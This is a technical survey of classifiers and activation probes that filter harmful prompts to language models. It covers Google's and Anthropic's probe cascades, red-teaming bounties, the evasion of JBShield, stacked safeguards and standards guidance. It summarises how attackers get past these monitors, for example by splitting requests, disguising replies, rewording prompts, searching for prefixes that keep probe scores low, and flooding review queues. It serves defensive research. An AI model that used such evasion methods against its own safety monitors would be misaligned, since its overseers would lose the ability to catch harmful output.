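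The researchers trained their probes on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts, and 41 conversations that became malicious over several turns. The test data also included very long prompts containing entire codebases. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful ones included a request for help with an attack before, after or within the code.

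Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using a weighted error. A false alarm on everyday traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, while a false alarm on a harmless question about security counted less than a missed attack. The last column of the table shows this error on the test data. The "reworded attacks" are requests that another language model rewrote to disguise their purpose.

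| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Maximum-based probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Highest attention-weighted average of 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
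| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The ordinary linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, and the attention probe missed seven out of eight. The maximum-based probe in the table sums ten maxima, each computed with different weights. It missed almost none of these attacks but flagged many harmless prompts. A version with 20 maxima flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

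The running average in the second row moves halfway towards each new token's score, and the probe uses the highest value the average reaches. In the invented example, a single token with a score of 4 after a run of tokens scoring −1 would raise the average to 1.5, so it smooths out isolated spikes much less than an average of ten tokens does. This probably explains some of the probe's false alarms.

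Kramár and colleagues selected the probe that computes attention-weighted averages over ten tokens. It handled long prompts well although it was trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the hidden states for up to a million tokens per prompt did not fit in the processors' memory. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found a probe with a weighted error of 2.5%, which was not statistically significantly different from the selected probe's error.

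A filter with a low weighted error can still miss most attacks of a particular kind. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, though its weighted error was only 3.5%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. Even the selected probe missed 26% of the conversations that turned malicious over several turns, while Flash missed 14%.

### Asking a larger model only when the probe is unsure

Running the selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as a classifier. Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with a language model, Flash, in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and Flash classifies the rest.

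When Flash handled 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. This is possible because the two make different mistakes, and the probe is most reliable when its score is very high or very low. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at about 1/50 of Flash's cost.

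The saving is large enough to matter even if the accuracy gain is not real. The error bars overlap, so the results are better evidence that the cascade matches Flash than that it beats Flash. The researchers also tried many thresholds on the test data, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is.

An operator can also get any average cost between those of two settings by choosing one of the settings at random for each prompt. For example, if one setting sends 2% of prompts to Flash and another sends 10%, using each half the time sends 6% on average. The expected error is then halfway between the errors of the two settings.

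Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the researchers write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite earlier work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and may be impossible. A language model wrote each of their own reworded attacks in a single attempt, and the selected probe missed 42% of them. In an earlier version, the attacking model was told whether each attempt had worked and could try again, but it didn't succeed significantly more often.

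### Constitutional Classifiers++

The Gemini probes classify a prompt before the model answers. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a filter that also monitors the reply as the model writes it. The filter is meant to stop answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Attackers got past it by splitting a request across harmless-looking parts of a prompt, or by having the model write its reply in disguised language. The reply classifier could not recognise the disguise because it did not receive the prompt. These attacks often made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that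 reduce accuracy less.

The researchers therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. This made the system harder to evade, but it took 50% more compute to run. They reduced the compute in two steps. First they put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic on to the larger one. Then, in the final system, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

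The probe uses the hidden values of all layers and computes a score after every token. It is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges, not to individual tokens. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token by exp(z), where z is the probe's score at that position, averaged over 16 tokens. A position with a score of 3 then has about 400 times the influence of one with a score of −3. The probe is therefore penalised very little for giving a low score to the harmless beginning of the harmful exchange, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless one.

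The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to obtain forbidden information. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and more succeeded when it used fewer layers. The probe almost matched a classifier built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 when both refused ordinary conversations at the same rate, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

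The probe and the separate classifier also ranked exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Combining them therefore worked better than using either alone. In the final system, when the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the separate classifier examines the exchange and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe score is 2 and the classifier score is −3, the final score is −0.25. The classifier can outweigh a mildly high probe score, but a very high one still affects the result.

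Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 to measure how often it would refuse real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. That figure may include real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The first published version of Anthropic's classifiers had refused 0.38%. But two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%, so the probe's main benefit is that it uses little compute.

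### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

Anthropic red-teamed the guarded model by offering people up to $35,000 to get it to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an answer if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, and they paid most for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all eight.

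| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions.

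The reduction in compute is clear, but testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the systems reliably. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% if attempts were independent. Attempts by the same person are not independent, which weakens the comparison further. The researchers also changed some of the questions and the rewards between tests.

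The participants found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table either. Expert attackers outside the reward programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The participants' failure to find one for the final system may therefore also reflect who took part and how long they tried.

The red-teaming is a harder test than the reworded prompts for Gemini, because participants could see which attempts failed and change their approach. But unlike the attackers in Carlini and Wagner's tests, they could not read the probe's weights or the model's hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

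Google DeepMind and Anthropic each tested their own system. They used different prompts, kinds of harm and definitions of success, so their results cannot show which system is better.

### Harm, topic and wording

A probe can score well without detecting harm. Suppose that most harmful training prompts mention passwords and few harmless ones do. A probe that detects passwords as a topic will separate the two groups, even in a test on new prompts from the same source. It will also flag a request for help with a forgotten password, and miss a harmful request on another topic.

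Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained small neural networks to detect harmful prompts from the last-layer hidden states of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The networks reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three sets of labelled prompts. A high F1 score means that a filter catches most harmful prompts and that most of its alarms are correct. But the researchers trained and tested each network on data from the same set, and they left all prompts written as jailbreaks out of the set with the 99% score.

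Khatri and colleagues also argue that hidden states give the defender an advantage, because an attacker who can only send prompts cannot see them. Such an attacker still changes the hidden states with every prompt and learns something from every refusal. The researchers leave tests against attackers to future work.

Several studies have found that probes do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) summarise some of them in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that the performance of last-token probes collapsed on new kinds of data, and that the probes had learned trigger words. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when harmful and harmless prompts shared a topic.

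Mishra and colleagues built their own test from existing requests, using or writing versions whose wording was misleading about whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests came with slang, misspellings or a respectable-sounding reason. Some harmless requests contained violent words, and others had the elaborate framing of a jailbreak. The researchers ran the resulting 2,248 prompts on 15 language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

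To compare the filters at equal false-alarm rates, the researchers set each filter's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself had refused, then counted the harmful prompts the filter caught. A typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. The table shows median results for filters that receive either hidden values from the end of the request or only the request's text. All the filters were trained on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, except Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify harmful text.

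| Filter | What it receives | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Hidden values | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | Hidden values | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | Hidden values | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.81 | 34.9% |
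| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard, which a different group proposed in 2025, measures whether a prompt's hidden values are closer in direction to the average for harmful prompts or the average for harmless ones. It ranked the reworded prompts worse than a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. The linear probe did better, but no better than a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small separate model computes to represent a text's meaning.

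On familiar kinds of prompts, the same filters on hidden values all had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and even the word-frequency classifier reached 0.96 to 0.98. Testing only on such prompts could not have revealed the differences in the table.

The hidden values had one clear advantage, on harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the comparable embedding classifier's. This gain required all 2,000 examples of each kind. The probes could also recognise harmless requests with alarming words, but when the researchers set the threshold using only those requests, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks.

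### A probe that follows the model's refusals

Mishra and colleagues got better results using hidden values from just before the reply begins. At this position, the original version of Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful prompts with only 100 examples of each kind, while the model itself refused 32%.

However, the hidden values at this point also determine whether the model will refuse. To find out whether a filter measured harm or the coming refusal, the researchers looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Suppose model A refuses prompt 1 and answers prompt 2, while model B does the opposite. If the filter measures only the harm in the prompts, it should rank them the same way for both models, so its ranking will match the refusals of only one. If it measures the coming refusal, it should rank prompt 1 higher in model A and prompt 2 higher in model B.

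From many such pairs, the researchers computed a number that is 0 if the score is the same in both models and 1 if it follows each model's refusals perfectly. On the reworded prompts, the number was 0.42 for Latent Guard just before the reply and 0.49 for the probability that the model's reply would begin with a refusal. It was between 0.05 and 0.15 for all 19 filters that used the end of the request.

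Every filter that caught clearly more harmful prompts than the model refused scored at least 0.25. Such a filter can detect when a model came close to refusing but then answered. However, it is likely to miss a harmful request that the model readily answers, which is when an operator most needs a second check. For example, the models refused only 4.7% of harmful requests with a persuasive justification. Three models that the researchers examined more closely each answered between 366 and 568 of these requests that also passed Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard at both positions.

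The advantage over refusals is also smaller than it looks. The researchers detected refusals by searching replies for certain phrases, which misses refusals that are worded differently. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or cleaned-up answers, or refusals that the search had missed.

Mishra and colleagues did not test attention probes or probes that combine scores from many tokens, so their results do not apply directly to the systems at Google and Anthropic. Those systems also had training examples for a narrower kind of harm. The study still shows that a high AUROC on data similar to the training data is poor evidence that a probe detects harm, and that developers should compare probes with simple text classifiers before attributing a probe's performance to the hidden states.

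### Rules that combine concepts

Breaking harm down into smaller parts can make a probe less dependent on topic. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) note that a detector trained on hate speech may also flag harmless conversations about ethnic cultures. They instead train a classifier on hidden values to recognise elements such as making a threat or asking for personal information, and let the operator combine these elements into rules.

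For example, a rule against phishing could apply if the model is creating content and that content tells somebody to click on a link, grant access or give personal information. A conversation about how to recognise phishing might meet only one of these conditions. As with the rules for network flows, an analyst can read the rule and see why it rejected an input, and an operator can change it without retraining the classifier.

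A rule that flags an input only when several elements appear together gives an attacker more ways to avoid it, because hiding any one of them is enough. This problem undermined a filter called JBShield.

### JBShield and the return of Mahalanobis distance

JBShield computes two scores from a language model's hidden states. One measures how much a prompt resembles harmful requests, and the other measures how much it resembles known jailbreaks. The filter flags the prompt if both scores exceed their thresholds and accepts it otherwise.

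JBShield's designers reported that no attacks of a certain type succeeded in some of their tests. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used knowledge of the filter to design an attack. The altered prompts almost always kept the first score below its threshold, while the second score stayed above its own. In five test settings on Llama-3-8B, the attack got harmful answers past the filter in 46% of cases on average and 53% at most. A second component of JBShield changes the model's hidden values to encourage a refusal. With this component, up to 31% of attacks still succeeded in the same settings.

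Derya and Sunar compared the hidden values of the evading prompts with the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its hidden values for harmful and harmless prompts. Under their sign convention, the comparison mostly gave positive values for harmless prompts and negative values for harmful ones. The evading prompts had values close to zero, which were uncommon in both ordinary groups.

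To detect this pattern, their replacement, RTV, measures the similarity to the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to those of the typical harmless prompt and the typical harmful prompt, and flags the prompt if both distances are too large.

Suppose RTV used one number instead of 15, and that harmless prompts averaged 0.2 and harmful ones −0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A prompt at 0 would be four standard deviations from the harmless average and six from the harmful one, so a filter with a threshold of 3 would flag it. A plainly harmful prompt at −0.3 would pass. RTV thus detects anomalies and relies on the model to refuse undisguised harmful requests.

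RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks. Each covariance matrix describes 15 numbers and so contains only 120 different values, which means 100 prompts of each kind are enough for a usable estimate. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 prompts designed to evade JBShield, and at 1% it caught 81% of them.

RTV did less well on attacks written in fluent language. At the 5% setting, it caught 72% of the prompts from one such method and 58% from another, whereas JBShield caught 97% and 77%. Fluent jailbreaks produce hidden values close to those of harmless prompts, so they are harder to detect as anomalies.

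Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. At most 7% of these attacks succeeded, and they took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. To succeed, an attack has to suppress the model's refusal while keeping all 15 numbers close to those of an ordinary prompt, and these goals usually conflict.

This is a good result for a filter whose attacker knows everything about it, but it comes from RTV's own designers, who tested only one language model. Most of the attacks reached the 600-step limit, so a longer search might have succeeded more often, as it did in the tests by Simonetto and colleagues. Derya and Sunar also note that others have evaded Mahalanobis detectors on raw hidden values by altering the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Derya and Sunar have not tested RTV against such attacks.

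## False alarms, layers and the worth of a first filter

Suppose a service receives 10 million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Each day the filter flags 90 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate inputs, so the share of its alarms that are correct is

90/(90 + 10,000) = 0.9%.

More than 99% of the alarms are false, although the filter is wrong about only one legitimate input in a thousand. If attacks make up a share π of all inputs, d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

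πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

| False-alarm rate | Legitimate inputs flagged per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change these figures. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the upper limit that Anthropic measured for its cascade, would produce 5,000 false alarms a day here.

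*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that sent pages to human analysts when its classification was uncertain. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, or about 2%. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used gradients.

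### Refusing or escalating

The best threshold depends on whether the operator refuses a flagged input at once or sends it to a second check. Suppose that in the service above, a missed attack costs $10,000, a wrongly refused input costs $10 and a second check costs $0.10. The second check stops 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate inputs. The first filter's strict setting flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of legitimate inputs, and its loose setting flags 98% of attacks and 1% of legitimate inputs.

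| Setting and response | Legitimate inputs refused per day | Attacks stopped per day | Benefit per day compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, refuse | 10,000 | 90 | $800,000 |
| Loose, refuse | 100,000 | 98 | −$20,000 |
| Strict, escalate | 100 | 86 | $853,000 |
| Loose, escalate | 1,000 | 93 | $911,000 |

The loose setting is worse than having no filter if the operator refuses flagged inputs, but it is the best of the four if the operator escalates them to a second check, because a false alarm then usually costs ten cents instead of ten dollars. If a person did the second check for $1 per input, the strict setting would be better again, at $844,000 against $821,000 for the loose one.

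The probe cascades at Google and Anthropic rely on the same saving. But escalation helps only if the second check does better on the inputs it receives. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, describes a small security model from the company Alias Robotics that can judge a request in a single pass or write out an answer more slowly. On a set of jailbreak requests, the company measured these rates:

| Check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
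|---|---|---|
| Fast | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Slow | 96.6% | 14.3% |
| Fast, then slow when unsure | 94.4% | 14.8% |

The cascade caught fewer attacks than the slow check alone and raised slightly more false alarms. On phishing emails, however, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless inputs) was 92.9%, compared with 92.5% for the fast check and 60.1% for the slow one. Mayoral-Vilches reports that combining the checks helps when they make mistakes on different cases.

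### When two filters miss the same attacks

The escalation example assumed that the second check recognises attacks flagged by the first filter as well as it recognises other attacks. People often make a similar assumption when they stack filters and reject an input if any of them flags it: they assume that the filters' misses are independent. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% (10% of 10%) pass both when the misses are independent, but 10% pass when both filters miss the same attacks, because the second catches nothing that the first missed.

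Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that examine the same inputs. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both filters miss 10%, this equals 1% + 9% · ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Attacks that pass both filters |
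|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the filters' misses nearly doubles the number of attacks that get through. Misses are likely to be correlated when filters depend on the same clue. For example, two filters that look for gibberish will both miss a fluent harmful request.

Correlation between filters reduces the number of attacks they catch together, but it also reduces their combined false alarms. If two filters each flag 1% of legitimate inputs, together they flag about 2% when their errors are independent and 1% when they flag the same inputs. An operator would therefore want filters that catch different attacks but flag the same legitimate inputs.

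### Three image detectors attacked together

He et al. (2017) tested whether several weak detectors make a strong one. They combined the kernel-density detector with two networks trained on adversarial images, one examining the image and the other a hidden layer. The system rejected an image if any of the three detectors flagged it. They first attacked each detector separately on CIFAR-10 and counted how often the resulting images also passed the other two.

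| Images made to evade | Pass the network that examines the image | Pass the network that examines a hidden layer | Pass kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that examines the image | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Network that examines a hidden layer | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Kernel density added little protection against attacks on the two networks. But each network caught about 80% of the images made to evade kernel density, so the combination would help against an attacker who knew only about that method.

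It helped much less against an attacker who knew about all three. He and colleagues took the highest of the three detectors' outputs and attacked it as if it were a single detector. The average change needed to fool the classifier and pass all three was 0.18 in Euclidean distance, up from 0.11 without any detector, and people still couldn't see it.

In another test, one general digit classifier and several specialists, each trained on some of the digits, had to agree on a label. The attack made them agree on the wrong label for every image tried. The changes to the images had to be 81% larger than for a single classifier, but the researchers still considered them small.

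### Seven safeguards around a language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layering on language models, using seven safeguards:

- a perplexity filter that scores stretches of 16 tokens
- a simple statistic that looks for odd tokens
- a guard model, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters that classifies prompts and replies
- a linear probe on a middle layer
- a linear probe on an early layer
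- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- a voting method that runs the model on four copies of the prompt with some characters changed and returns a reply from the majority, whether that is to refuse or to answer

The researchers set the thresholds of the perplexity filter, the token statistic and the probes to flag about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. Their main test used Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and 100 harmful requests. A genetic search tried combinations of 30 fluent sentences in front of each request, looking for one that passed the safeguard and got an answer. They ran every search three times, then repeated the experiment with a language model that rewrote the request itself.

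The table shows how often each attack got a harmful answer, and how many of 100 harmless prompts on similar topics the model or the safeguard refused.

| Safeguard | Genetic search succeeds | Rewriting model succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
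| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| System prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Voting | 65% | 19% | 20% |

Only the guard model gave much protection against the genetic search. The rewriting model got past the guard far more often, even though it tried about 24 prompts per request to the genetic search's roughly 720. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard flags the added sentences as a jailbreak but classifies many of the rewritten requests as harmless. Someone who tested only the genetic search would have concluded that the guard stopped nearly everything. The system prompt did nothing against the genetic search. It was the best safeguard against the rewriting model, but it also caused the most refusals of harmless prompts.

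The perplexity filter's success depended just as much on the attack. It blocked every prompt that ended in a machine-generated string of tokens but none of the fluent prompts.

### A probe that blocked 89% and then nothing

The middle-layer probe blocked none of the 300 prompts from the genetic search. In an ordinary test, it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of the 100 unaltered harmful requests.

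The search could check each candidate against the probe and return only one the probe accepted. Its prompts scored 66 points lower on average than the plain requests. Their highest score was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2. Lowering the threshold to catch them would have increased the false alarms, and the probe already flagged 26% of the harmless prompts on similar topics. The early-layer probe was partly a topic detector, since it separated two collections of harmless prompts (AUROC 0.87) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64).

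On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. But without a safeguard, the same search had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests, so the probe stopped almost no attacks that would have worked. A block rate can exaggerate a filter's value if the model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway.

### Three ways to measure diversity

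Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions about a stack of safeguards:

1. If an attacker targets each safeguard separately, do the same harmful requests get through?
2. If every safeguard receives the same prompts, do the same prompts get through?
3. How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed?

The answers can differ because an attacker might get a request past the perplexity filter with one wording and past the guard model with another, even though no single wording passes both. The formula for two filters applies only to the second question, but an operator mostly needs the answer to the third.

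Leaving out the guard model, the correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the genetic search with no safeguard had a similar average correlation, 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When the researchers accounted for this, the average correlation between the safeguards fell by 71%. The results therefore show neither that any two safeguards share a weakness nor that the safeguards are independent.

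For the second question, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30 and the token statistic 7. The perplexity filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their results agreed perfectly. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also running the prompts without any safeguard, which reveals when safeguards agree only because they have no effect.

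To answer the third question, they attacked whole stacks with the genetic search. The prediction in the table is the share of requests that had got past every member of the stack separately.

| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Perplexity filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
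| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and system prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token statistic and voting | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The stack of six did better than its strongest member, but by less than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between predicted and measured success to interactions between the members.

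Chance in the search may explain much of it. Two searches with no safeguard, each succeeding on 74% of requests and with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 · 0.74 · 0.26 = 67% of requests.

This is the figure predicted for two of the pairs, although it involves no safeguard. Counting only the requests on which several searches succeeded makes any stack look safer than it is, because each search sometimes fails by chance. Attacking the whole stack avoids this error, whatever its cause.

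There was no search on the harmless prompts, so their results are better evidence that the safeguards interact. For 60% of these prompts, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal when tested alone. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that the model answered under each safeguard alone. The system prompt and the voting method change what the model writes, and together they can cause a refusal that neither causes alone. On a second collection of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the stack refused all but two.

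Adding six safeguards to the guard model lowered the genetic search's success rate from 3% to 2% and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%. On Llama-2, none of the 300 attacks on the full stack of safeguards succeeded, but the stack also refused every harmless prompt in both collections.

These figures come from two small, old models and single prompts, so a current commercial system may behave differently. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful. When one of the researchers relabelled several hundred answers, mostly ones the grader had judged inconsistently or declined to judge, measured attack success rose by up to six percentage points per safeguard, but the findings about pairs stayed the same.

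### What follows a rejection

Human review takes a lot of staff time when most alarms are false. If a reviewer needs two minutes per input, the 10,090 daily alarms in the first example take 336 hours, or 42 people working eight hours each. Reviewers who see one attack among a hundred harmless inputs may also start approving inputs without looking closely.

An attacker can make this worse by flooding the system with junk data, which raises the number of detections and wastes analysts' time. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, lists this technique in a copy published by CIRCL, a Luxembourg computer incident response centre. In the example, 10,000 junk inputs would double the queue but increase the service's traffic by only 0.1%. A real attack could then wait hours for review, which matters if the system has already acted on the input.

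A safe fallback handles flagged inputs without a reviewer. A bank can process a flagged loan application with fixed rules, and an assistant can answer a flagged request without access to email or files. Legitimate users who trigger a false alarm then get worse service but still get an answer. The fallback must be hard to exploit, because an attacker may want to trigger it. If a delivery robot stops whenever its filter rejects a camera image, anyone who finds a pattern that the filter rejects can stop the robot by printing the pattern and showing it to the camera.

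Attackers can also cause a filter to reject someone else's input. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which text planted on a web page disrupts an assistant that reads the page. If a filter rejects any request containing suspicious text, planted text could make it reject every request that uses that page. Removing the suspicious passage and answering from the rest would limit the damage, but the filter would first have to find the passage.

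A third response is to limit repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is then 23% in five attempts and 99% in 100. A limit of five attempts per account helps considerably, but an attacker who opens 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts. Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts but also deter some legitimate users.

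Banning users after several alarms punishes people who use the service a lot. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless inputs a month triggers one false alarm on average. If the errors are independent, a rule that bans anyone with three or more alarms in a month would ban about 8% of such users in a month. False alarms also tend to cluster among certain users, such as security professionals who ask about attacks every day, so those users would be banned more often.

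### What current guidance asks for

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write that systems for detecting harmful prompts and replies can add assurance as part of a layered defence. They warn that these detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. They also cite Tramèr's proof and conclude that detecting attacks on classifiers is about as hard as building a robust classifier.

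They name three types of defence that have held up better: adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing. Formal verification proves mathematically that small changes to an input cannot alter its label. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most frequent label. All three reduce accuracy or require more computation.

For language models, the taxonomy also suggests limiting the number of queries, returning less detailed output, and monitoring use so that operators can respond to successful attacks. Because current defences are incomplete, it advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output. For example, a model that reads untrusted web pages should not also have permission to send private files.

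ATLAS, which MITRE updated in 2026, recommends detecting and blocking inputs that deviate from known harmless behaviour, resemble earlier attacks or come from suspicious internet addresses. PromptRiskDB's *Technical* list reproduces this recommendation. MITRE also advises organisations to publish less technical information about their machine-learning systems, which makes it harder to design an attack for a particular filter.

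OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, recommends similar measures. Its *Input threats* lists monitoring, rate limits, access controls and the handling of both single anomalous inputs and suspicious series of inputs. It also recommends hiding the model's confidence, since many attacks need detailed output. It notes that such measures lose their effect if the attacker can prepare the attack on the same model or a similar one. RAND, a US research organisation, lists automated anomaly detection among security controls and calls for blocking potentially malicious traffic in both directions.

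None of these documents certifies a filter. The NIST taxonomy states that its guidance is voluntary, and the other three are catalogues of measures. A company can truthfully say that it follows them all without having measured its filter's detection rate against an attacker who knows the filter. A customer who wants to know this rate has to ask for the test results, including which attacks the testers used, what they knew about the filter, and how many legitimate inputs the filter rejected at the same threshold.
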